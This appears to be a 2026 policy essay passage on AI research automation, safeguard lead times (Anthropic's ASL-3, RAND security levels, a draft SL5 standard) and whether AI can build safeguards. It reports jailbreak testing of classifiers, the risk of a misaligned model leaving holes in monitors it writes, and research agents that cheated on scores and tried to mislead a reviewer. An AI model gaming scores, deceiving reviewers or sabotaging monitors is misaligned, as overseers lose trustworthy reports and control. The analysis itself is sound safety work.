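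The order of events also makes it hard to attribute most of the speed-up to automation. The speed-up in Epoch's index began in 2024, well before Claude led any appreciable share of Anthropic's research. That share was still under 1 percent in February, about two months before the release of Mythos Preview, the model that appeared to bring more than eight months' progress in two. OpenAI declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity five days before it announced its research intern and eleven weeks before it released a model at the High level for self-improvement. Unless OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model, the systems that helped build Astra were below the High level.

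A model that writes the code for a human's experiment saves time without leading the research, and a count of the research AI leads would leave out that help. So the timing is good evidence that automation was not the main cause of the crossings up to September, but only weak evidence that it was not a minor cause.

In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the steep acceleration in the company's curve in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, "and only in a smaller part to automation". He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This is the most direct statement available from anyone with access to the data, and it covers the months in which OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity. But it is one company's judgment about itself, and OpenAI gives no percentages or method that an outsider could check.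 In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam is also sceptical, reading the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

In one of the tests that earned GPT-6.2 Astra its High rating, the model has to find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed. In another, it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model, and thezvi describes its improvement there as a huge jump. These are good reasons to think the model can do useful research. But the tasks are short and have clear scores, and a model can do very well on them while chips, large training runs or human decisions still hold up the company's overall progress.

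The case that automation is speeding up progress is strongest at Anthropic, where METR's central estimate in October was that progress had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. Better research seems to be the remaining explanation. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, says that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration. But people as well as AI systems find ways to use chips more efficiently, so this doesn't show that automation caused the gains.

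Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its internal version of the Epoch index gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, places that score on a newer, higher trend line that began with Mythos. On Epoch's own version, Anthropic had been behind OpenAI but has now caught up, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scoring about the same. thezvi therefore sees at least some chance that Anthropic's trend changed because the company gained resources and shifted its focus. A company that is catching up gets faster even if the frontier does not. This explanation would matter for forecasts because catching up ends when the gap closes, whereas automation can continue to build on itself.

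Anthropic's statements about AI research automation changed within weeks. On 1 September it said that Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate Anthropic's research was in line with current trends, and that METR's external testing was consistent with this. On 22 September it said that its measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and that Opus 5.5 was far from able to substitute for its researchers. Seven weeks later it announced that it had met its threshold for research automation.

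These statements can both be true. The September finding concerned a lasting speed-up that Anthropic could trace to AI. The November announcement relied partly on expectations about future models, and Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation be a plausible cause. The announcement is therefore a reason to expect shorter preparation windows, but it doesn't establish that automation had already shortened them.

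Automation was probably a minor cause of the crossings up to September 2026. Reasoning models, renewed progress in pretraining and heavy spending on chips explain most of what the public measures show, and the spacing of the thresholds explains much of the rest. Automation could plausibly account for a large part of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress since the summer, but nobody has published figures that separate its effect from that of catching up or of better work by people. Its contribution appears smaller at OpenAI, though it is growing.

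A developer that plans around the gaps between danger levels in 2025 and 2026 is therefore relying on a period when people still did most of the research. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably make a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining research as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe to use.

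## How long do the safeguards take to build?

Judging by dated announcements, Anthropic took somewhere between seven and 20 months to build filters against weapons misuse and security against criminal groups. Security against the most capable states would probably take several years. That figure comes from expert estimates and targets, because nobody has yet built such security.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

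Anthropic first described ASL-3 in the policy that took effect on 19 September 2023. On 15 October 2024, it published detailed plans for the ASL-3 safeguards and said that its teams were already building them. It switched them on when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not confirmed that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for requiring them, but could no longer rule that out.

These dates give only a range for the lead time. Anthropic was working on the safeguards seven months before activation, and it presumably started no earlier than 20 months before activation, when it described the level. The end date is also uncertain, because Anthropic said in October 2024 that many of the security measures were already in place. The nine months assumed earlier for a hypothetical biological filter is therefore towards the short end of Anthropic's range.

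The plan for deployment safeguards had four layers, so that misuse that got past one might still be caught by another:

- **Access controls.** Most users get the standard safeguards. Partners such as safety testers can get looser ones if Anthropic judges them trustworthy and their work beneficial.
- **Real-time classifiers.** These score both the request and the answer, and update the score as the model produces each token, so they can stop an answer halfway through.
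- **Slower monitoring.** A cheap model scans finished conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model for a closer look.
- **Rapid response.** When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic retrains and retests the classifiers. If it can't do so immediately, it changes the model's instructions as a stopgap.

Testing took up a good part of the schedule. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype of the classifiers. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be deployed. Anthropic built a lighter version and invited the public to attack it for a week in February, more than three months before activation. Four people got past all eight levels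 of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The security plan listed 17 groups of controls. Under some of them, Anthropic gives employees only temporary access to the weights, allows only approved software on staff computers, and plants fake weights as bait to expose intruders. A company can buy and install some of these controls, but others take longer because they change how researchers work. For example, a company can't sensibly take away researchers' direct access to the weights until it has built tools that let them work without it.

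On 14 May 2025, eight days before activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude more insider threats. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision and put the details in the policy's changelog.

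The researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could comply. He also pointed out that outsiders don't know how many employees have the kind of access to weights that now puts them outside the standard. If a large share of the staff has that access, the revision was not minor.

There is a reasonable case for the change, since a developer that waited until it could stop every skilled insider would have gone without ASL-3's other protections until then. But Anthropic could have made that case months earlier, when it would have looked less like fitting the standard to the security it had. The exclusion affects more than the risk from disloyal staff, because controls on insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices (RAND, 2024).

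The 20 months is an upper bound on the time Anthropic took to protect its weights against the attackers still in scope on 22 May. The ASL-3 record gives no lead time for protection against sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic removed that requirement before the deadline.

### What security against states demands

RAND based its security levels largely on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. At SL3, a developer assumes an attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and an attacker has to defeat two independent layers of security. A company can do most of this if it is willing to change its software and rules.

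SL4 requires developers to use dedicated hardware, rather than software or general-purpose machines, to enforce security rules at the most critical points. This hardware limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy them out, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic adopted controls on outgoing data as part of ASL-3, but SL4 requires a limit that an attacker cannot switch off by taking over the software. SL4 also calls for four independent layers of security and may require changes to how data centres are set up.

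At SL5, model weights that are not being used to serve customers are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight independent security layers. Nobody enters unsupervised. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier. If a critical system fails, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if the failure is costing the company money.

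RAND estimates that a company could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if it made them a priority. These include moving all copies of the model weights onto a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Confidential computing, another urgent recommendation, is harder. It uses special hardware to protect the weights even while a chip is processing them, and it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

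RAND says the measures needed against the most capable states may take "significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop and deploy. This is the most cited long estimate, but RAND gives it only as an example, without a schedule to support it. It could easily be off by a couple of years in either direction.

RAND also expects a company to need help from the national security community to reach SL5. A company can't run a foreign intelligence service to find out who is trying to recruit its staff, and the US government has declined to share some of its technology for making hardware tamper-resistant. Part of the lead time therefore depends on how quickly a government decides to help.

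The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The long lead times are largely unnecessary if the first group is right, but if the second is right, even five years of work would not produce a working safeguard. RAND's benchmark is a compromise between these views, so its lead time depends on a definition that many security experts would dispute.

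RAND normally advises companies to complete one level before spending heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply. But it advises a company that may need several levels within a few years to start the slow measures from the higher levels alongside the easier ones. RAND gave similar advice about research secrets in later work from July 2026. It said developers that might eventually need the top levels of protection should plan their buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, even if they are years from completing them.

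### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has tried to turn this advice into a list of requirements. Security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators take part in it. In March 2026, a year after the group was founded, Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of its standard (version 0.1), which covers only work that a developer has to plan years in advance. It leaves most of the other controls that SL5 needs for later versions.

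The attacker in the draft is an operation equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The Task Force wants developers to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

One of the draft's main use cases is an AI company approaching fully automated AI research. The reasoning is that such a company's models would be worth more for internal research than for serving customers, so a rival state would have strong reasons to steal them, or to sabotage them if it couldn't. The draft also counts misaligned models as a kind of insider threat. It says many of the same defences should help against them, but doesn't yet include any measures aimed specifically at them.

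Three groups of requirements account for much of the long lead time.

**Shielded facilities.** Everything connected to the protected network must be inside a hardened area that meets an applicable part of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding stops radio signals from leaking out. Nobody may use a wireless device inside. Builders should include as much of the shielding as possible in the original construction, so a developer that has already built an ordinary data centre may face expensive alterations.

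**Security features in AI chips.** The chips have to block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt data that passes between chips, resist physical tampering and refuse to run unauthorised code. Engineers have to include these features before *tapeout*, when the finished design goes to the factory. A developer that asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips. The draft notes that memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor, and that makers of commercial chips do not plan for physical attacks. It suggests that a developer might be able to avoid relying on chip makers by running only code verified to be unable to leak data, though this would make the developer's own software more complicated.

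**Vetted staff.** The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level may enter the hardened areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Candidates fill in a private version of the US government's background questionnaire, and those for the two highest levels are also interviewed. The company screens staff again every 13 to 18 months, depending on their level. New staff need vetting too, so the company can't fix a shortage by hiring at the last minute.

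Inside the protected network, the draft places the weights in even more isolated enclaves, where only tested and signed code can run. AI systems doing research can still write and run experiments without full human review, but only in confined spaces outside the enclaves. This is meant to let the research continue while limiting what any experiment can reach.

### Why the slowest item sets the date

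Other publications give timelines besides the Task Force's. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank IFP, proposes a two-to-three-year effort across the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months for activation, while the draft standard gives six. The table lists these timelines alongside the measured cases and Anthropic's jailbreak-finding goal of February 2026.

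| Safeguard | Time | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 filters and monitoring | 7 to 20 months | Measured from published dates |
| ASL-3 security, without sophisticated insiders | 7 to 20 months, with some controls ready earlier | Measured from published dates |
| Finding jailbreaks better than outside testers | 7.5 months | Measured from goal to completion |
| Most of the urgent protections for weights | About 1 year | Estimate by RAND |
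| National effort towards SL5 | 2 to 3 years | Proposal by Nevo |
| Being able to choose SL5 | About 3 to 5 years from March 2025 | Target in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues |
| Measures against the most capable states | 5 years, as an example | Estimate by RAND |
| Activating SL5 after preparation | 3 to 6 months | Untested target |

All three measured times may be too short, because a developer often starts work before it announces a plan or sets a goal. The SL5 estimates also aren't independent. Nevo led the RAND study, and the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from that study, so their rough agreement on a few years is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

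A developer can work on buildings, chips, staff and software at the same time, so that the slowest determines the total lead time. For example, if suitable chips took 36 months, a shielded data centre 30, vetted staff 18 and software 12, a developer that started all four together couldn't reach SL5 before month 36. Halving the software time wouldn't change that date, but starting on the chips six months late would move it to month 42. The real date would be later, because vetted staff have to install the chips in the finished building and then test the whole system.

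The early parts may still stop weaker attackers while the developer waits for the chips. But as RAND points out, extra spending on one type of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. A state that can't break into the network can try to bribe an employee or tamper with a delivery of chips.

This is why the Task Force separates preparing for SL5 from operating under it. Completing the slow preparations gives a developer the option to move to SL5 later without having to do so now. Once they are done, the remaining lead time is the time it takes to activate SL5, as long as the preparations are kept up to date.

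The gain is easiest to see in terms of the buffers described earlier. Using the same illustrative rates of progress, and ignoring detection delay, a developer would need the following distance from a threshold:

| | Progress at 9x a year | Progress at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting SL5 from nothing, in 3.5 years | About 2,200x | About 4.8 million x |
| Activating SL5 after preparation, in 6 months | 3x | 9x |

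Even 2,200x is too far ahead to forecast, so developers can't use capability tests to decide when to start SL5 as a whole. They might be able to use them to decide when to start the last six months of work, if they have already done the rest on a fixed schedule.

Waiting to activate SL5 also postpones most of the disruption. Suppose that working at SL5 reduces a company's research output by a fifth. If the company moved to SL5 three years before it needed to, it would lose more than seven months of research. If it prepared the option and waited, it would lose only what it spent on preparations. For this reason, Nevo argues that creating the option does not in itself slow AI progress.

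That is true of the strictest working rules, but the preparations still compete for money, chips and skilled engineers. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The essay proposes that the US government first build small prototypes that can run models but not train them from scratch. These would show which designs work, and in an emergency they could also securely house a model found to be dangerous only after training.

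An option can also become harder to use over time. Staff leave, and a building designed for one generation of chips may not have enough power or cooling for the next. A company that buys new chips without the security features would lose part of its option even if everything else were ready. Nobody has yet tried to move a working AI company onto an isolated network in six months. Regular rehearsals would give some evidence about whether this is possible, but they would also cause some of the disruption that the option is meant to postpone.

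### Lost productivity and unproven designs

The people working on SL5 take the burden on researchers seriously. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the Task Force's leaders, warns that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes usually do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. US security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and few frontier engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

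The draft standard answers each of these, though not always convincingly. Engineers can work from a hardened office in a city such as San Francisco, connected to the data centre by encrypted links. Private vetting replaces government clearances. Most research can take place outside the enclaves, under looser rules than those for the weights. RAND similarly thinks better interfaces could ease the conflict over how many people should have access, because researchers who can test a model through a restricted tool have less need to handle its weights.

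But private vetting may be too weak against a determined state. A company can't see the records a government investigator can, and according to the draft, adequate vetting may need classified contracts or new laws. That would bring back some of the delay private vetting was supposed to avoid.

Isolation could also interfere with training. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and any transfer too large for its outgoing data limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Developers that spread one training run over several sites might have to stop doing so or use a very different method. The draft suggests, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange their updates once a day on physical drives. That might slow training a great deal, and a company would fall behind rivals that had no such rule.

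Nevo argues that competition is a reason for governments to act. A company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage, while much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. Preparing for SL5 without yet working under it reduces this problem, because it puts the company at less of a disadvantage. But even companies that have prepared may each still hope that another will put SL5 into effect first.

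The designs themselves may not work. Data from the internet could carry hidden attacks on the AI systems that read it, and no known method reliably detects those designed by a skilled adversary. The draft therefore requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, but says this will not be enough without a research breakthrough. It also leaves open whether encryption can protect long-distance links against a leading state. Thiergart asks whether a company could keep serving a model to customers at all under SL5.

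It seems right to wait for better designs before spending tens of billions of dollars on full-scale data centres, and Nevo's plan to build prototypes first is largely consistent with this. But the need for better designs is a poor reason to delay the prototypes, because a design stays unproven until someone builds and attacks it, and that work is part of the lead time. It is also a poor reason to delay asking chip makers for basic security features. Requesting a feature that turns out to be unnecessary wastes some money and effort, but if an essential feature is missing, the developer has to wait for the next generation of chips.

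Many of the measures would also be worth having even if SL5 as a whole proved impossible. Nevo argues that each of the proposed actions would improve security by itself. A data centre that fails to stop the most capable state might still stop most other attackers, so the money would not be wasted. This argument is stronger for vetting and data limits than for the most expensive shielding, which mainly guards against attackers with rare skills.

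### How secure are developers in 2026?

There is little public evidence on this, partly because companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that a few might have begun some of the work for SL4 and that others were well behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no company had stated its level publicly.

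In the same talk, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops. RAND's benchmark for SL2 allows weights only on servers, so a company that permitted this had not fully met SL2. This suggests that the estimate was, if anything, generous. The talk also covered the case of a Google engineer who had left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Chip designs are not weights, but the case suggests that even a company with a strong reputation for security can have trouble with insiders.

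Companies' plans were modest too. According to Nevo, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework called for only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties.

For 2026, the public evidence mostly concerns what developers lack. The draft standard found gaps in the commercial chips available in March. In July, RAND wrote that most frontier developers might already be taking the basic steps to protect their research secrets, but this was a guess and covered only the two lowest of five levels. OpenAI tightened its security quickly that summer, so some controls can evidently be added much faster than the table suggests, but this is weak evidence of how long buildings or chips take. No frontier developer appears to have published an independent audit that places it on RAND's scale. Most developers were therefore probably around SL3 at best in 2026, though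 one or two could be further along without outsiders knowing.

Even so, SL5 remains out of reach for the developers that may need it first. The Institute for Security and Technology predicted that, unless something changed, AI companies would reach thresholds for automated research before anyone achieved SL5. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold. If the Task Force succeeds on schedule and a company then takes six months to activate SL5, the company will have SL5 protection 20 to 44 months after that announcement, unless AI speeds up the security work too. Anthropic's threshold does not require full automation, so the gap for the draft's main use case could be shorter. There would be no gap only if full automation came in mid-2028 or later.

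## Can AI shorten the safeguard work too?

AI systems that can do AI research can presumably also do some safety and security engineering. If they speed up both kinds of work equally, the next danger level arrives sooner but so do its safeguards, and faster progress creates no new shortfall. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models that help build their successors can give the same boost to *alignment* research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

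OpenAI is more confident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it wrote that it expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. It thinks this will let its safeguards scale with the capability of its models. OpenAI didn't say how much time it expects to save. The saving depends on how much of a safeguard project AI can speed up, as well as on how fast the AI is.

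### When AI speeds up only part of a project

Suppose two danger levels are 24 months apart, and a developer that reaches the first starts a 24-month safeguard project for the second. At the old pace, it finishes just in time. Now suppose AI can do 60 percent of the project four times faster but can't speed up the rest:

new lead time = 24 × (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 4) = 13.2 months

If AI progress has also tripled in speed, the 24-month gap shrinks to 8 months and the safeguard is 5.2 months late. Without any help from AI, it would have been 16 months late. But even a much faster AI can't cut the lead time below 9.6 months, because the 40 percent of the project that AI can't speed up still takes that long.

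The table shows the shortfall at three speeds of progress. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 is twice the old speed, and OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement uses five times.

| | Progress 2x as fast | Progress 3x as fast | Progress 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between danger levels | 12 months | 8 months | 4.8 months |
| Shortfall with no AI help | 12 months | 16 months | 19.2 months |
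| Shortfall if AI does 60% four times faster | 1.2 months | 5.2 months | 8.4 months |
| Shortfall if AI does 60% instantly | None | 1.6 months | 4.8 months |

To keep up with tripled progress while working four times faster, AI would have to take over 89 percent of the project.

These figures are illustrations, and nobody has published real ones for a safeguard project. The closest thing to a measurement of the factor of four is a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, which the company reports in *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

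This arithmetic also applies to capability research, which has its own fixed parts, such as large training runs. If both kinds of work had the same fixed share and got the same help from AI, they would speed up equally. Safeguard work therefore falls behind only if a larger share of it is hard to automate, or if it gets less help. Whether it falls behind probably varies by safeguard.

### Which tasks can go faster

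| Task | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing security software | Most of the coding and debugging | Human review, moving live systems over |
| Red-teaming | The search for attacks | Fixing what the search finds |
| Training classifiers | Test cases, training data, experiments | Training runs, trials with real users |
| Security features in chips | Parts of the design and its checking | Manufacturing, waiting for the next chip generation |
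| Shielded buildings | Plans and paperwork | Construction |
| Staff vetting | Searching records | Interviews, access to government files |
| Outside review | Reading documents, repeating tests | Reviewers' own judgement, negotiating access |
| Government approval | Drafting applications | Official decisions, new laws |

AI's gains are most obvious in coding. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But as Anthropic produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. AI can do some of the reviewing too. The company calculated that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

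Red-teaming offers the best direct evidence that AI can shorten a step in safeguard work. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it built an automated system to compete with them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company compared the two on eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of its classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months, which makes it at least 14 times faster than a four-week bounty.

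Anthropic judged this contest itself and has not yet published the details. Finding weaknesses faster also doesn't mean fixing them faster. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and Anthropic says the bottleneck in cyber defence has moved from finding flaws to patching them. However, a safeguard such as a classifier is easier to fix than software that thousands of organisations run.

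Physical work is at the other extreme. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, according to its *Previous goals*. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments, was running real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and planned to isolate some systems that serve models soon. This was faster than it had expected, but it hasn't said how much AI helped. It had also planned to test corresponding physical security controls, but mostly set these aside for other work.

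The formula above also overstates how much time AI saves when tasks run in parallel, as they would for SL5, because finishing the software sooner doesn't help if the chips and buildings take longer.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The most detailed study of AI doing safety research is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They asked AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a true answer to agree with the user.

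Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The score combined three to five benchmarks so that a method had to improve on all of them. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

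The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models treated with these methods nearly always did better than the untreated model in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

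For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for six researchers' proposals. The best human proposal did much better than that average, and Anthropic puts the agents' lead over it at only 20 percent.

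The comparison favours the agents in several ways. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea but could not see its score and improve it, whereas the agents scored roughly 150 methods per failure. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that researchers at the leading companies might have done better with more time and resources. They therefore take the result to support a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

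A second experiment is closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. The best of the more than 50 solutions it tried closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. Here, though, Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. Alignment training also has to cover more than the ten failures.

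In an earlier Anthropic study with similar results, AI agents worked on the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week recovered 23 percent of the performance lost to weak supervision. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. In its one-line summary on the *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical.

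That seems right for problems with a quick and reliable score, but it doesn't tell us much about other problems, which Chen and colleagues expect to be different. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each test of a fix would take days instead of half an hour. Failures that nobody has noticed have no benchmark at all. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, the same AI system would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities more than the work on safeguards.

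### Trusting safeguards that AI has built

A misaligned model that helps write the monitoring software for its successor could deliberately leave a hole in it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI-built safeguards can fail even if no model sabotages them. They set deliberate sabotage aside and ask what could go wrong if the AIs doing the research are merely imperfect.

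Their argument starts from a distinction between crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy ones, where they may not. Writing code for an experiment is a crisp task, while deciding whether a hundred experiments show that a new model is safe to use is a fuzzy one. People are systematically bad at some fuzzy judgements. An AI system that learns from human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss. In most sciences, researchers correct such errors over time, but a developer may not get that chance if the error leads it to deploy a dangerous model.

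AI agents doing research may also make the same errors, because they share weights and training data. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on an assumption that has a one-in-twenty chance of being false, the chance is at least one in twenty, and a developer that misses the shared assumption will be far too confident that the model is safe.

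The best reply is that many safeguards can be tested regardless of who built them. Engineers can check whether a jailbreak gets past a classifier, or test a limit on outgoing data by trying to exceed it. Chen and colleagues defend their choice of problem on these grounds, since they can use benchmarks fixed in advance to judge whether a method works. Still, passing a test shows only that the attempted attacks failed. Testers could miss a deliberate hole that opens only for a particular input.

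Their study also found that agents sometimes cheated to get a better score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. No cheating attempt became the reported method for any failure. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor and the agents were both Opus 4.8 and may share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

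A developer can also use an older, better-understood model to build safeguards for a newer one. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is an example, but the models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year. A model with a year's record of good behaviour would be much further behind the newer one and might be too weak for the job.

People have to check the AI's work, which reduces the time saved. In the 24-month project, AI reduces 14.4 months of work to 3.6. If people need another two months to verify it, the lead time rises from 13.2 to 15.2 months. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out how much checking is enough. Researchers could give agents problems that people have already solved, but too recently for the solutions to appear in the agents' training data. They could also tell an AI system to hide errors in a set of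 papers and see whether reviewers find them.

Until such tests give good results, it makes sense to rely on AI more for classifiers and security software than for judging whether a model is misaligned. Unfortunately, a company that automates its research needs that judgement most.

### Who gets the chips and the staff

None of these gains will happen unless developers give safeguard teams enough computing power and people. If a chip shortage limited AI to a twofold speedup on its share of the 24-month project, the lead time would be 16.8 months, and the shortfall when AI research runs at triple speed would grow from 5.2 months to 8.8.

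Some of the work is cheap. The agents in the ten-failure study cost about $4 an hour each to run, while the company paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips for training. Safety staff also benefit from general improvements in coding models without anyone building special tools for them.

Running a safeguard can take far more resources than inventing it. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards also took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The engineers who move research onto secure systems would often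 otherwise be helping to build the next model.

Developers have a commercial reason to fund safeguards, since a missing one can delay a product. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. But this reason is much weaker for a safeguard that will matter two models later than for one the next release needs. Safeguard projects also compete with each other for staff. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its isolated-network project from May to September 2026 so the same people could work on more immediate security improvements.

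Rivals make the choice harder. A 2026 open letter, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced on his website, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. That pressure probably increases as AI takes over more research, because a developer then gives up a larger gain in capability for each hour of computing time it spends on safeguards.

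## By what point must safeguards be ready, under company frameworks and the law?

Most company frameworks require safeguards against misuse by the time the developer releases a model. Their rules for models that only employees use are less consistent, and their rules for models still in training mostly concern security. The laws now in force add few deadlines and mainly require developers to publish a framework, follow it and report on it.

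The right deadline depends on the danger, and a single deadline at release would suit only misuse filters. A developer can reasonably finish those just before release, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. Security has to work during training, because thieves can take weights as soon as they exist and a long training run saves many copies along the way. Safeguards against misalignment have to be ready before the model gets tools and access, which usually happens inside the company first.

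### OpenAI's deadlines for High and Critical models

OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a High model, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A Critical model needs safeguards and security controls during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

The rules for High models also vary by domain. In cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, because a model that can hack might get around the sandboxes and monitors that contain it. In self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls. Leaving out misalignment safeguards is strange, because nearly all of the help that defines this level happens inside the company. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

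The omission made little difference for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI released at this level, because OpenAI also rated it Critical in cybersecurity, so the stricter rules applied anyway. The omission would matter for a model that was excellent at research but mediocre at hacking. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any model that is High in any domain, rather than as a requirement.

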